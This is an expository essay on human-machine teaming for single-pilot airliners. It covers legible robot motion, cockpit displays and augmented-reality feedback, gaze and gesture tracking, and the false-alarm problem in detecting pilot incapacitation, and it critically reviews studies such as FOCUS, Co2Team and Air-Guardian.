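A robot's reach is a useful cue only if the pilot can tell early enough where it is going. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. The straightest path to a lever is usually the most predictable, but if two levers lie in roughly the same direction, the pilot may not be able to tell which one the robot is reaching for until its hand has almost arrived. Swinging the hand wide of the wrong lever makes the goal clear sooner, though the movement is less predictable.

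They modelled the observer as someone who assumes that the robot moves efficiently. For each possible goal, the observer asks how wasteful the path so far would be if that were the real goal, and gives the goal this weight:

weight = prior × exp(−extra cost)

The prior is how likely the goal seemed before the arm moved. The extra cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from there, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. Dividing each goal's weight by the total gives its probability.

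Suppose an arm is reaching for either the landing-gear lever or the flap lever, and the pilot considers them equally likely. With invented costs for illustration, a direct path to the gear lever has an extra cost of 0 if the goal is the gear and 0.5 if it is the flaps. This weights the two goals 1 to 0.61, so the probability of the gear is 1/1.61, or 62 per cent. An exaggerated path that curves away from the flap lever has an extra cost of 0.2 if the goal is the gear and 2.2 if it is the flaps. At the same stage of the reach, this path raises the probability of the gear to 88 per cent.

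In a real cockpit, the pilot has often just asked for something. The last column of the table below assumes the pilot has called "gear down" and is therefore 90 per cent sure the arm will go to the gear lever.

| Arm's path | Probability of gear, with equal priors | Probability of gear, after the call "gear down" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, to the gear lever | 62% | 94% |
| Exaggerated, to the gear lever | 88% | 99% |
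| Direct, to the flap lever by mistake | 38% | 85% |
| Exaggerated, to the flap lever by mistake | 12% | 55% |

Exaggerating the robot arm's reach adds almost nothing when the arm is doing what the pilot asked. When the robot has misheard the request, a pilot watching a direct reach is still 85 per cent sure that all is well, while a pilot watching an exaggerated reach is close to 50 per cent sure and likely to look again. Legible movement is therefore most valuable when the pilot's expectation is wrong, as is the sight of a second pilot's hand.

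Dragan and colleagues showed people videos of a robot, a person and a moving dot, and asked them to stop each video once they knew the goal. Viewers generally did better with the legible movements. In a follow-up the same year, Dragan and Srinivasa found that the exaggeration had to stay within limits, because viewers began to suspect the robot was heading for something else when its path was very exaggerated. The simple model cannot predict this because it includes only the goals on its list. A cockpit panel has dozens of neighbouring switches, so a wide swing away from one could easily look like a reach for another.

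A later experiment, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), used a shared task with a real robot instead of videos. People worked more fluently with the robot when its movements were legible than when they were merely predictable, and movements planned only to reach the goal without collisions could harm coordination. This is encouraging for cockpit robots, but the participants had to watch the robot to do their part of the task. A pilot flying an approach is looking at the runway or the instruments and may see the robot's arm only in peripheral vision.

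### Whether the machine needs a body

Comparisons of robots with on-screen characters tend to favour the robots. In *The benefit of being physically present*, Li (2015) reviewed 33 experiments and found that people generally judged a robot more positively, and found it more persuasive, when it was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. The difference seemed to come from the robot's presence and not just its mechanical body, because a video of a real robot had no clear advantage over an animated character.

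Persuasion is a questionable benefit in a cockpit. In *The benefits of interactions with physically present robots over video-displayed agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2011), people were more likely to follow a robot's request to put books in the rubbish when the robot was physically present than when it was on a screen. A pilot who goes along with a strange request because a robot is in the next seat is no more aware of the situation, and may be less willing to question the request. None of this research measured whether people with a robot beside them knew more about what it was doing.

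People also expect more of a robot that looks and behaves more like a person, according to several studies cited by Tokadlı and Dorneich, whose own case-study participants wanted a teammate with body gestures. In one survey, people judged which jobs suited a robot more by its appearance than by its abilities. When a machine fails to meet these expectations, people trust it less and interact with it less over time. Trusting it too much is more dangerous in the short term. A pilot who sees a humanoid facing the windscreen might assume that it is looking out for other aircraft, even if its software cannot do this. 정 reports that KAIST's own president said success with physical AI does not depend on how closely a robot resembles a person.

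Gestures can affect people even when the machine has no need to make them. In *Meet Me Where I'm Gazing*, Moon and colleagues (2014) had a robot hand water bottles to 102 people. People reached for the bottle significantly earlier when the robot turned its head towards the place where it would hand over the bottle. The robot could deliver the bottle without moving its head, so the researchers had added the glance purely as a cue, which accurately showed where the bottle would arrive.

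A cockpit robot could easily make the same gesture misleadingly. When a first officer looks at the landing-gear lights, the pilot flying infers that someone has checked them. If a robot reads the lights through a camera in its head, that inference is sound, because turning the head is part of the check. But if its software gets the gear position from a data connection, the robot can turn its head towards the lights even when no data has arrived, which could reassure the pilot when nobody has checked the gear. A designer who wants the robot to glance at the lights can prevent this by making its head turn only after the software has received a valid reading.

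## Showing actions on displays when the machine has no body

Software that doesn't physically move the controls can still show its actions on the cockpit displays. A display can draw a box around a value as the software changes it, or mark which checklist items are assigned to the software. Augmented-reality glasses, which add computer graphics to the wearer's view of the cockpit, can highlight a physical switch. Graphics are easier to install than a robot and can show things that no gesture can, such as a route the aircraft has not flown yet. But they work only if the pilot looks at them in time. A pilot watching the runway can feel a linked stick move, but is unlikely to notice a small box on an overhead panel.

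The evidence comes from one simulated space station, a simple driving task and a few small flight-simulator trials in which a hidden person played at least part of the software's role.

### Where the pilot has to look

Suppose the fuel is out of balance and the software is about to open the crossfeed valve, which lets an engine draw fuel from the opposite tank. The most direct way to show this graphically is to mark the valve's symbol on the fuel page while the valve is opening. The mark links the action to a place, as a colleague's hand on the switch would, but the pilot may not have the fuel page open.

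A checklist can show the software's name beside the "crossfeed" item and tick the item when the software has finished, so the pilot knows whose job it is and whether it is done. But unless the designer ties the tick to a sensor on the valve, it may mean only that the software sent the command.

A preview shows the pilot an action before the software takes it, for example with a dotted outline around the valve and a five-second countdown. This gives the pilot time to object, as a colleague's hand resting on a lever does. A pilot who is reading a chart during the countdown will miss that chance, so the software should wait for the pilot to respond before taking actions that are hard to reverse.

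The table compares these graphics with three others. It is an analysis of the designs, not experimental data.

| Graphic | Where the pilot must look | What a pilot looking elsewhere can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on the control or value | The display or panel that the action affects | The whole change, if the mark disappears too soon |
| Owner's name on a checklist item | The checklist | That the software has finished, stopped or handed the item back |
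| Preview of the next action | The place where the preview appears, before the action starts | The chance to object |
| Icon | A fixed status area | The message, or which of two similar icons appeared |
| Avatar (an animated figure) | The figure, then whatever it is pointing at | The gesture, or its target |
| Augmented-reality overlay | Through the glasses, towards the real control | Anything attached to a panel outside the pilot's view |

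Most of these graphics spread the feedback around the cockpit. With centralised feedback, a single panel reports everything in text or speech. The pilot always knows where to look, but has to work out which part of the aircraft each message is about. Distributed feedback also shows each action on the part of the interface it affects.

### An experiment on a simulated Mars station

Tokadlı and Dorneich compared the two arrangements in an experiment published in 2022 as *Autonomy as a Teammate*. They designed it with astronauts in mind rather than pilots. Crews today rely on Mission Control to lead the response to an emergency, but a crew on Mars could not, because a radio message can take 20 minutes to get there. A software assistant would have to provide some of that help.

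Forty-four participants worked with a prototype assistant in a computer simulation of a Mars station and evaluated two versions of its feedback. The centralised version used a single text and voice interface. The distributed version gave the same information but added graphics throughout the interface to show what the assistant was doing. If the assistant closed a valve, for example, a person using the distributed version could read or hear about it and also see it happen on the part of the display that showed the valve. Participants had to resolve events with either a low or a high task load.

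Participants found the assistant more like a teammate with distributed feedback than with centralised feedback. They also reported being more aware of it and more confident that it supported their decisions and shared the work. They resolved low-load events faster with centralised feedback and high-load events faster with distributed feedback. In their later summary of the experiment, Tokadlı and Dorneich give the direction of these differences but not their size.

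The summary says participants reported their own awareness, and it mentions no test of what they knew, such as freezing the simulation and asking which task the assistant was working on. Someone who has missed one of the assistant's actions doesn't know it and may still report high awareness. The times people took to resolve events are objective, but they don't measure how well people understood the assistant's part in those events.

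Teammate-likeness is even less closely related to awareness. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, trace the concept to Wynne and Lyons, who defined it as the extent to which a person sees a machine as an altruistic, benevolent, interdependent, emotive, communicative and synchronised teammate rather than just a tool. A person could rate a machine highly on all six qualities and still be wrong about which valve it had just closed.

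The result suggests that visible actions affect how people see a machine, which a label does not seem to do. Hoffmann and colleagues asked people to imagine a working day with an AI system, described to some as a teammate and to others as a tool. On a five-point scale of teammate-likeness, the two groups rated it 2.68 and 2.56 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .298). However, these participants only read about the system, so they are only loosely comparable to people who worked alongside one.

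### Why distributed feedback might be slower and then faster

Tokadlı and Dorneich's explanation, based on what participants told them, is that the added graphics made it clearer what the assistant was doing and why, so participants could get on with the task instead of trying to work that out. This accounts for the advantage at high load but not the disadvantage at low load.

A simple explanation for both is that the graphics cost some time in every event and save some time for every action the assistant takes. Suppose that with centralised feedback a person needs five seconds per action to read the message and find the part of the station it refers to. The graphics cut this to two seconds, but looking them over adds nine seconds to each event. For n actions, the times in seconds are then:

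centralised = 5n

distributed = 9 + 2n

With one action, centralised feedback takes 5 seconds and distributed feedback takes 11. With three actions, both take 15 seconds, and with six, distributed feedback is faster, at 21 seconds against 30. These invented numbers illustrate how the benefit of distributed feedback may depend on how much the assistant is doing rather than how busy the person is. A pilot working hard to fly by hand in turbulence while the software makes a single change would have to deal with the extra graphics for little benefit.

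Other explanations also fit the results. Participants with little to do may have been slower because they explored the graphics out of interest, which wouldn't make the display any worse. At high load, participants may have saved time by trusting the assistant more and checking it less. The higher confidence ratings are consistent with this, and speed gained this way would be undesirable. Tracking participants' eyes and having the assistant occasionally make a mistake could separate these explanations. Participants who were faster because they understood more should catch mistakes that those who had stopped checking would miss.

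Besides changing where the feedback appeared, the distributed version added graphics that repeated much of the information participants already had in text and speech. A central panel with a good diagram of the station might have worked just as well.

### From a space station to a cockpit

In some ways, a Mars station is a reasonable stand-in for a cockpit with one pilot. In both, a person shares the work with software that acts on many different systems, and has to keep track of the software while dealing with something unexpected. But a pilot also has to keep checking the aircraft's attitude, speed and height, whatever else has failed, while a station stays where it is as the crew investigates. Looking at an extra graphic is therefore riskier in flight.

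A person can probably take in much of a computer interface in a few glances. But in an airliner, the autopilot panel is below the windscreen, many of the system switches are overhead, and the radios are on the console between the seats. If the feedback were spread across these places, the pilot would have to look further for it, so the graphics would have to save more time to be worth having.

Pilots also have more procedures to rely on than the crew in the simulation, who faced events they had never met and had no procedure for. A pilot dealing with an engine fire can already predict from the checklist much of what the software will do next, so a graphic adds less when everything goes to plan. It would be more useful when the software departed from the checklist.

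The closest cockpit evidence from Tokadlı and Dorneich is an experiment in which 20 pilots flew a simulator with an autonomous co-pilot. The pilots delegated tasks through an interface called Playbook and relied on it to follow the co-pilot's actions and reasoning. Pilots will evidently use such a display if they have one. But the experiment compared the software with a human colleague, not one display with another, so it doesn't directly support distributing the feedback.

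### Icons and avatars

An icon in a fixed place saves the pilot from searching the cockpit, but it has to convey its meaning in a very small picture. Three experiments completed in 2025 tested gesture-based icon messages, which show a machine's message as a picture of a gesture. There was one type of icon for each level of situation awareness (perception, understanding and projection).

In the first experiment, participants could tell the three types apart. The other two experiments used a low-fidelity driving task that divided participants' attention. Under these conditions, icons designed for understanding improved situation awareness more than icons designed for projection. For projection, written messages worked better than icons.

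This is not very surprising, because a projection often depends on a time or a condition. An icon can easily show that the software is balancing fuel, but it is much harder to draw "I will stop in three minutes unless the left tank keeps falling". A designer could use icons for what the software is doing now and words for what it will do next, though words take longer to read. Driving is similar to flying an approach in that people have to keep looking back at the view ahead. But the driving task in this study was simple, and the drivers had far less to supervise than an airline pilot does.

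An avatar could use more familiar gestures, such as turning its head towards the fuel page before the software opens the valve. The pilot would then have to look at the avatar and then at the fuel page, whereas a mark on the valve needs only one look. An avatar that moves constantly could also draw the pilot's eyes when nothing important is happening. NASA's captains sometimes found even a video of their real first officer distracting.

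Tokadlı and Dorneich, who favour embodiment, suggest that graphics of an autonomous crew member's actions can help maintain awareness when it has no physical presence. For this, a picture of the valve it is operating seems more useful than a picture of a face. An avatar might be better for showing states that have no place on a panel, such as listening to the pilot or waiting for an answer.

### Augmented reality in the Co2Team trials

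The European project Co2Team developed an assistant for a pilot flying alone. *A human factors' approach for multimodal collaboration with Cognitive Computing* (Dormoy, André and Pagani, 2021) reports that pilots interviewed for the project preferred speech as the main way of communicating with it. Speech leaves the pilot's hands and eyes free. But the assistant might have too much to convey at once, and a pilot who is looking up won't see a message on a display low in the cockpit. The project therefore added augmented reality, which can put information wherever the pilot is looking. Dormoy and colleagues also warned that using several channels badly could overload the pilot's eyes and ears at the same time.

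*A Study of Human-Machine Teaming For Single Pilot Operation with Augmented Reality*, by Minaskan, Pagani and colleagues, reports the first results, from 18 pilots who each flew alone in an Airbus A320 simulator. The study compared flying with no assistant, with one that answered when asked, and with one that volunteered information. A hidden person voiced the assistant, called Jack, and switched its graphics on and off.

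The pilot began the descent to Bremen with little fuel and had to abandon the first approach. The wind then shifted and part of the electrical system failed, so the pilot had to prepare to land in the opposite direction before the fuel ran out.

With the proactive assistant, the pilot wore Microsoft HoloLens 2 glasses, which showed four kinds of graphic:

- **A virtual side panel** listed the current problems, so the pilot had to turn towards it.
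- **Numbers above the autopilot panel** gave the values to enter, each directly over the matching field.
- **Highlights on the overhead panel** picked out the switches the pilot needed.
- **Warnings in the upper part of the view** moved with the pilot's head.

A warning that moves with the pilot's head is hard to look away from, but it may cover something behind it, such as the runway. A highlight attached to a switch covers much less, but the pilot sees it only after turning towards the panel.

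A later report by Minaskan, Alban-Dromoy and colleagues, *Human intelligent machine teaming in single pilot operation*, covers 22 pilots and adds a proactive assistant that explained its information. Both reports compare lone pilots with the same kind of two-pilot baseline, and their group sizes are similar. They probably share many of the same flights, so they should not count as independent results.

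| Condition in the later report | Pilots | Mean age | Mean flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pilot crew | 10 | 30.9 | 3,125 |
| Alone, no assistant | 5 | 28.2 | 2,240 |
| Assistant that answers when asked | 5 | 35.0 | 2,700 |
| Proactive assistant, no explanations | 7 | 35.7 | 3,685 |
| Proactive assistant with explanations | 5 | 48.4 | 3,670 |

Pilots rated their own awareness with a questionnaire called SART, which adds their ratings for understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating for the attention the situation demanded. The average score was 22 with the explaining assistant and 15.1 for two-pilot crews, but Minaskan and colleagues report that the difference was not significant. They nevertheless conclude that the proactive assistants resulted in better awareness. Even if the difference is real, age or experience could also explain it, because the table shows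 that pilots with the explaining assistant were on average 20 years older and had about 1,400 more flight hours than those who flew without one.

Workload did not differ significantly either (χ² = 3.48, p = .482). On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 63 for two-pilot crews, 73.1 with the assistant that answered when asked, and 70.2 with the one that gave explanations. With groups of five to ten pilots, the experiment could have missed quite large effects in either direction.

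The timing of an overlay matters as well as its position. In the earlier report, the proactive assistant sometimes did not account for what the pilot was doing at that moment, which forced the pilot to switch tasks or do two things at once. Minaskan and colleagues think this contributed to overload in some cases. A human first officer who sees the captain entering a new altitude will usually wait a few seconds before mentioning the fuel.

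Jack could not press a button or take control, so these trials had no cockpit actions by the machine to show. The highlights showed pilots what to do next. The same graphics could mark a switch that the software was about to operate, but the pilot would then need to know whether to press the switch or leave it to the software. A mistake either way could leave the switch in the wrong position. The trials did not test whether pilots could tell the difference.

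### What HAIKU's assistants displayed

HAIKU, another European project, developed AI assistants for six jobs in aviation. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research-results service, lists two for the cockpit. One helps startled pilots, and the other helps pilots plan a new route. The report covers the project up to February 2024 and describes the development of both assistants, but gives no results from pilots.

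Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, in *FOCUS*, describe a trial of a startle assistant. A sudden event such as a lightning strike can fix a pilot's attention on one thing, so FOCUS points out flight values that the pilot has stopped checking. It works in four steps:

1. An eye tracker records which values the pilot looks at.
2. The software gives each value a score, which falls while the pilot looks elsewhere. How far it falls depends on the time, the importance of the value and how fast the value is changing.
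3. When the score drops below a threshold, a coloured "caution" box appears around the value. If it keeps dropping, the box changes to a more prominent "warning".
4. The box disappears when the pilot looks at the value.

Five professional pilots tried FOCUS in an A320 simulator. All five flew a scenario with a lightning strike on final approach, and three also flew one in which the cargo shifted after takeoff. The software did not yet detect startle itself, so a person decided when the pilot needed help. (*Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) has since reported that software could tell the two reactions apart with up to 85.7 per cent accuracy.)

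The pilots rated the boxes 3.85 out of 5 for usefulness. One noticed a change of speed only when a box appeared, and another said the boxes saved him time on checks he was already planning to make. But when pilots did not look at every instrument, more boxes appeared, until some pilots felt overwhelmed and did not know where to look first. The eye tracker made this worse by repeatedly failing to register that pilots were looking at the heading and at their alignment with the runway, so red boxes stayed around values they had already read.

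FOCUS also had a panel on a tablet beside the pilot that showed how the assistant was working, why it had switched itself on and which values needed attention. During the emergencies the pilots did not look at it, because they were too busy flying the aircraft. The trial was small and had no comparison group, but this result fits the finding from the Mars station that a separate panel was a disadvantage at high task load. Explanations that pilots need during an emergency probably have to appear where they are already looking.

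The assistant announced that it had started by showing an icon of two people supporting each other on three of the main displays for half a second. Duchevet and colleagues call the icon subliminal, but all five pilots noticed it. One said it disturbed his scan of the instruments but also helped him to "take a step back". No pilot noticed a simulated heartbeat on the wrist during the scenarios, although all of them had felt it in training. Pilots under stress can miss even a cue that they don't have to look at.

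Like the highlights in Co2Team, the boxes in FOCUS direct the pilot's attention but do not show the machine's actions. A designer could adapt them to show actions by boxing any value the software changes and removing the box once the pilot looks at the value. That glance would be some evidence that the pilot had received the cue, which a first officer who silently moves a lever often lacks. The evidence would be weak, because a pilot can look at a number without noticing that it has changed.

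In CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the European JARVIS project describes simulator flights with an assistant called AIR-DA and says it is still evaluating the data, so more evidence from the cockpit may follow.

### Clutter, missed changes and late displays

Keeping each mark on display for longer makes the pilot less likely to miss it but adds clutter. The average number of marks on display is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long each one lasts. If the software takes 12 visible actions a minute and each mark lasts five seconds, there is one mark on display on average, but a pilot who studies a chart for ten seconds will probably miss one completely. If each mark lasts 30 seconds, the pilot will miss far fewer, but there will be six on display on average.

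Professionals miss changes even on displays they use all the time. One of HAIKU's other assistants works out the order in which aircraft should use a runway and shows it to the tower controller. When the order changes, the numbers change and arrows appear. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) report in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that some participants missed the arrows in the first round of testing, and suggest that the arrows may need to be more obvious. That would help if only a few things changed, but if every assistant in a cockpit had more obvious arrows, each would again become harder to notice.

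Removing a mark once the pilot has looked at it is a better solution in principle, but the FOCUS trial shows how much it depends on the eye tracker. A designer could also combine marks, so that six small fuel transfers produced one mark and a running total. Routine actions could fade quickly from the main displays but stay in a central list. The graphics would then show what is happening now, and the pilot could check the list later for anything they missed.

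Old information can be more dangerous than missing information because it looks normal. Kirwan and colleagues considered what would happen if the connection between the runway assistant and its display failed. The controller would keep seeing the old order, without the assistant's changes. They concluded that the controller must always be able to see whether the connection is working. In a cockpit, the display could grey out or cross out any value that had not been updated recently.

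A shorter delay can matter too. If an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, a display that runs three seconds late shows it 100 feet too high. A mark that appears three seconds after the software selects a new target altitude is usually harmless during a long descent. The same delay is much riskier when the aircraft is about to level off, because the pilot may see the aircraft behave unexpectedly before seeing the reason.

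Displays can also show an action before the aircraft has completed it. The wheels take several seconds to lock after the software orders the landing gear down. If the graphic changes as soon as the software sends the order, a pilot may think the gear is down when one wheel has jammed. The display needs different symbols for an action that the software has planned, one it has ordered and one that a sensor has confirmed.

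Augmented reality graphics can appear in the wrong place as well as too late. The Co2Team researchers attached their graphics to fixed places in a stationary simulator. In a real aircraft, the glasses would have to distinguish the pilot's head movements from the aircraft's own movement, including in turbulence. On an overhead panel with rows of similar switches, a highlight that is off by a couple of centimetres could mark the wrong switch.

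## Letting the machine read the pilot's gestures and gaze

FOCUS draws boxes around the values a pilot has stopped checking, so it has to track where the pilot is looking. Other cues would also be useful to an autonomous crew member. A human first officer who sees the captain reaching for the flap lever doesn't need to give a reminder, but software with no view of the pilot can't detect the action until the lever moves. Cameras and other sensors could capture some of this consequential communication, but the software would still have to interpret it.

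### From a sensor to a response

Suppose a pilot flying alone reaches for the landing-gear lever on approach:

1. **Sensor:** a camera films the pilot's arm, and an eye tracker estimates where the pilot is looking.
2. **Recognised behaviour:** software finds the joints of the arm and hand in the picture and classifies the movement as a reach for the gear lever.
3. **Inferred task or state:** from the reach, the height and the speed, the software infers that the pilot is preparing to land.
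4. **Response:** the software opens the landing checklist, or warns that the aircraft is too fast to lower the gear.

Errors accumulate along this chain. If each of the first three steps were right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time. Even when a camera shows the hand's position perfectly, the pilot may only be steadying themselves in turbulence.

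Gestures that pilots use as commands avoid most of the third step, because the pilot and the designer agree on their meaning beforehand. The European project PEGGASUS built a camera system that recognises five such gestures. Ten airline pilots tried it in a simulator, where they could acknowledge air traffic control messages with a gesture. CORDIS's *Cockpit camera system monitors pilots' eye-gaze and tracks hand-gestures* reports that this worked faultlessly during simulated collision-avoidance manoeuvres. A pilot can repeat a command gesture if nothing happens, but a pilot who reaches for a lever isn't trying to signal to the system and may never find out that it misread the reach.

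If software mistakes an ordinary movement for a command, it may acknowledge a message the pilot has not understood. Designers should therefore choose command gestures that pilots rarely make by accident. Dormoy and colleagues suggest using gesture and eye tracking alongside speech, for example when a pilot points at something while talking about it. The spoken words would help the software distinguish deliberate pointing from an incidental hand movement.

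### Accuracy in simulators and in flight

Recognising ordinary cockpit actions is still difficult. For *A Lightweight Framework for Pilot Pose Estimation and Behavior Recognition* (2025), researchers in Nanjing filmed 20 flight trainees in an airliner simulator under different lighting. Their software locates 17 points on the body and 21 on each hand, then classifies the action.

| Action | Software's accuracy | Accuracy of manual methods |
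|---|---|---|
| Touching the touch screen | 78.2% | 98% |
| Pushing the throttle lever | 75.3% | 99% |
| Lowering the landing gear | 47.4% | 97% |

The paper describes the first two results as approaching manual accuracy, which is generous. The 78.2 per cent figure also appears as an overall score that combines measurements with experts' ratings, so it may not measure recognition alone. The software made mistakes when one object hid another or blended into the background. For example, it reported a touch on the screen when the pilot's finger was over a button in front of the screen.

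The poor result for the landing gear matters less once the lever has moved, because a switch can detect its position far more reliably than a camera can. A camera is useful mainly before then, when a colleague could still say "stop". The software then has only part of the movement to analyze, so it will probably do worse than it does with the whole action.

High accuracy figures may not apply to new pilots. *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) examines a gesture system for rescue drones that had near-perfect scores. Its developers had split their video frames at random, so the same people appeared in both the training and test data. The Nanjing paper gives the number of images in each set, but not whether the same people appear in both.

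Eye tracking works well in a simulator. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the PEGGASUS system located the gaze of 17 participants with an average error of less than 1.1 cm, on instruments 80 to 110 cm away. It took 60 measurements a second with a delay of about 32 milliseconds. It used near-infrared cameras because cockpits can be very bright or very dark.

Gaze is harder to track in real flight. Murthy, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *Eye Gaze Controlled Interfaces for Head Mounted and Multi-Functional Displays*, had a pilot wear eye-tracking glasses in a jet trainer. The error stayed below 5 degrees at up to three times normal gravity, but grew at five times and in inverted flight. At 80 cm, an error of 5 degrees is about 7 cm, so the tracking is accurate enough to identify which display the pilot is looking at, but often not which number on it.

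On two further flights of about 56 minutes each, more than 51 per cent of the gaze samples were faulty, even though one of the flights involved only gentle manoeuvres. Murthy and colleagues attribute the faults to bright light and a limited tracking range. The glasses lost the pilot's eyes when he looked down at the displays without lowering his head. About 97 per cent of the gaps began or ended near the edge of the tracking range, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the paper's definition of the edge covers 64 per cent of the field.

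Vibration is easier to deal with when the pilot is giving a command. In a transport aircraft, three air force pilots selected targets on a screen by looking at them. They found this harder during takeoff and landing, but it became easier when the software selected whichever target was nearest to their gaze. This method is risky when software is used to infer what a pilot has checked, because it could wrongly record that the pilot read a neighbouring instrument.

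The European call for proposals, CORDIS's *Development of a system for pilot eye gaze and gesture tracking*, was for a system that could cope with glasses, turbulence and strong sunlight. CORDIS's reports on PEGGASUS contain no separate accuracy figures for those conditions or for gloves. Gloves could be a particular problem for software that relies on 21 points on each hand, especially if its developers trained it on bare hands.

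### Air-Guardian

Some systems go further and use the pilot's gaze to decide who should control the aircraft. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, describe Air-Guardian, which they developed at MIT. Conventional protection systems intervene when a pilot's commands would take the aircraft outside safe limits. Air-Guardian intervenes when the pilot is looking somewhere different from the parts of the scene that matter most to its own neural network:

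1. The network, trained on two hours of expert flying in the simulator, works out its own control commands from the view ahead.
2. An algorithm called VisualBackProp calculates how much each part of the image contributed to those commands. The result is a saliency map, which Yin and colleagues treat as the network's attention.
3. The software finds the map's weighted centre, d = Σwx / Σw, where x is the position of each pixel and w is its importance.
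4. An eye tracker measures where the pilot is looking. If this is further from the centre than a set threshold, Air-Guardian takes control. Otherwise the pilot keeps it.

The paper's equation has the last rule backwards, but the text makes the intended rule clear. The method can blend the two sets of commands, but in the simulator test, control switched completely from one to the other.

Reducing the saliency map to one point can be misleading. Suppose the image is 100 units wide, with equally important obstacles at 20 and 80. The weighted centre is 50, in the empty gap between them. A pilot looking at either obstacle is 30 units away from that point, while a pilot staring into the gap matches it. Yin and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a type of network whose saliency map concentrates on the next waypoint, but a busy scene could still have several important places.

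Six people without training in the task flew a simulated aircraft through a canyon, ten times with Air-Guardian and ten times without. The collision rate fell from 46 to 23 per cent with Air-Guardian (p = 0.0004), and the average score for reaching waypoints and staying in the air rose from 0.31 to 0.49. Six people also flew a real drone towards a red camping chair, eight times with Air-Guardian and eight times without. With it, the average maximum speed fell from 1.56 to 1.10 and the average maximum distance from the direct path fell from 1.03 to 0.86, though the second difference was borderline (p = 0.05). In at least some of the drone tests, the "pilot's" attention came from a network trained to imitate a pilot, not from an eye tracker.

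These results show that Air-Guardian helped beginners, but not that gaze was a good way to decide when to intervene. Any competent autopilot that sometimes took over from a beginner might have prevented some collisions. Isolating the value of gaze would have required a comparison with a version that took over equally often but at random. The researchers avoided using trained pilots because the network did not fly better than a professional.

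A professional may also look away from the view ahead for good reason, such as to check the fuel. And a pilot can look at the right place and still turn the wrong way. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot guarantee safety because it does not check the pilot's commands while the two attention measures agree. They suggest adding safety limits, which would make the system a supplement to conventional protection.

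The pilot also needs to know when control has shifted. MIT News' *AI co-pilot enhances human precision* reports feedback that an indicator such as a bar might make this clearer, but the pilot would also need to see which part of the scene had prompted Air-Guardian to take control.

### Showing the inference to the crew

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million research programme of the 1990s, showed the crew what its software had inferred about them and let them correct it. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes how the software adjusted the displays of an attack and scout helicopter to suit the crew's current tasks.

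The software inferred what the crew was doing without cameras, by comparing their control actions and events outside with a model of the mission's possible tasks. If someone fired small arms at the helicopter, for example, the sensors might not detect it, but the pilot would probably swerve, turn the weapons and use the radio. From this pattern, the software could infer that the crew was responding to an enemy. It would then replace navigation symbols on the map with information about threats.

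That change would be unhelpful if the crew actually intended to fly on past the enemy. Each pilot therefore had four small illuminated buttons, which showed in text:

- the current phase of the mission
- the pilot's most important task
- the co-pilot's most important task
- the software's most important task

By pressing a button, a pilot could replace the inferred task with the right one.

Eight pilots, in four crews, tested the system in a Boeing simulator in 1998. They rated the usefulness of the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, where 4 meant "of considerable use". On a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), they gave 4.15 for how often the software recognised that they were responding to an enemy. They gave 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for how often it mistakenly inferred that they were responding when they meant to continue past the enemy. Some complained that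 they had not had enough training with the buttons. All eight could have switched off the automatic display changes, but they left them on throughout their full missions.

Miller and Hannen suggest that the buttons may have made pilots more willing to tolerate the mistakes. This is plausible, but nobody flew the same system without the buttons. Pilots' workload ratings fell from 57 to 46 out of 100 with the associate, but that drop reflects all of the associate's functions, not only the buttons. The simulation also tested intent inference for only one task, so it is unclear how well four buttons would work if the software were guessing about dozens of tasks.

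It is useful to show the software's inference even when it is right, because a pilot who knows that cameras are recording may assume the software has detected a reach or a glance, and leave something unsaid. If the display shows "preparing to land", the pilot knows that the software has inferred the intention correctly, and if it still shows "holding", the pilot can correct the software before it offers the wrong checklist. The correction has to be quick, and the inference should be displayed before any response that would be hard to undo.

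### When a quiet pilot looks incapacitated

A mistake matters most when the software infers that the pilot can no longer fly. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) classifies incapacitation as total or partial, and as obvious or subtle. A seizure usually causes total and obvious incapacitation. A pilot short of oxygen may still move and talk but react slowly and make poor decisions. Some conditions develop gradually enough for pilots to report them themselves.

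Suppose one pilot is flying the cruise at night while the other sleeps. The autopilot is on, the radio is quiet, and the pilot is reading a weather report on a low display:

1. The controls have not moved for 12 minutes, and the eye tracker has lost the pilot's eyes because the pilot is looking down.
2. The software records no control inputs, no gaze and little head movement.
3. It infers that the pilot is incapacitated.
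4. It sounds an alarm, wakes the other pilot and locks the controls.

The first two steps are accurate. The error is treating a quiet flight and a missing gaze signal as signs of illness. Software should at least distinguish closed eyes from eyes it cannot find. It should also compare the pilot's activity with what the flight requires. Failing to answer two radio calls is abnormal even in cruise, when a pilot can normally go twelve minutes without touching anything.

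False alarms are a serious problem because incapacitation is so rare. Rutten and colleagues cite a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. At that rate, even an impressive monitor that caught 99 per cent of them and gave one false alarm every 10,000 hours would give about 100 false alarms and fewer than one real one in a million hours. Only about one alarm in 225 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could give only one false alarm in about 2.2 million hours.

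This calculation somewhat understates the share of alarms that would be real, because it leaves out partial incapacitation, for which there are no reliable figures, and pilots who fall asleep. If events worth catching were 100 times more common, about 31 per cent of the alarms would be real. Even then, most alarms would wake a resting pilot needlessly, and sleep inertia might impair that pilot for half an hour.

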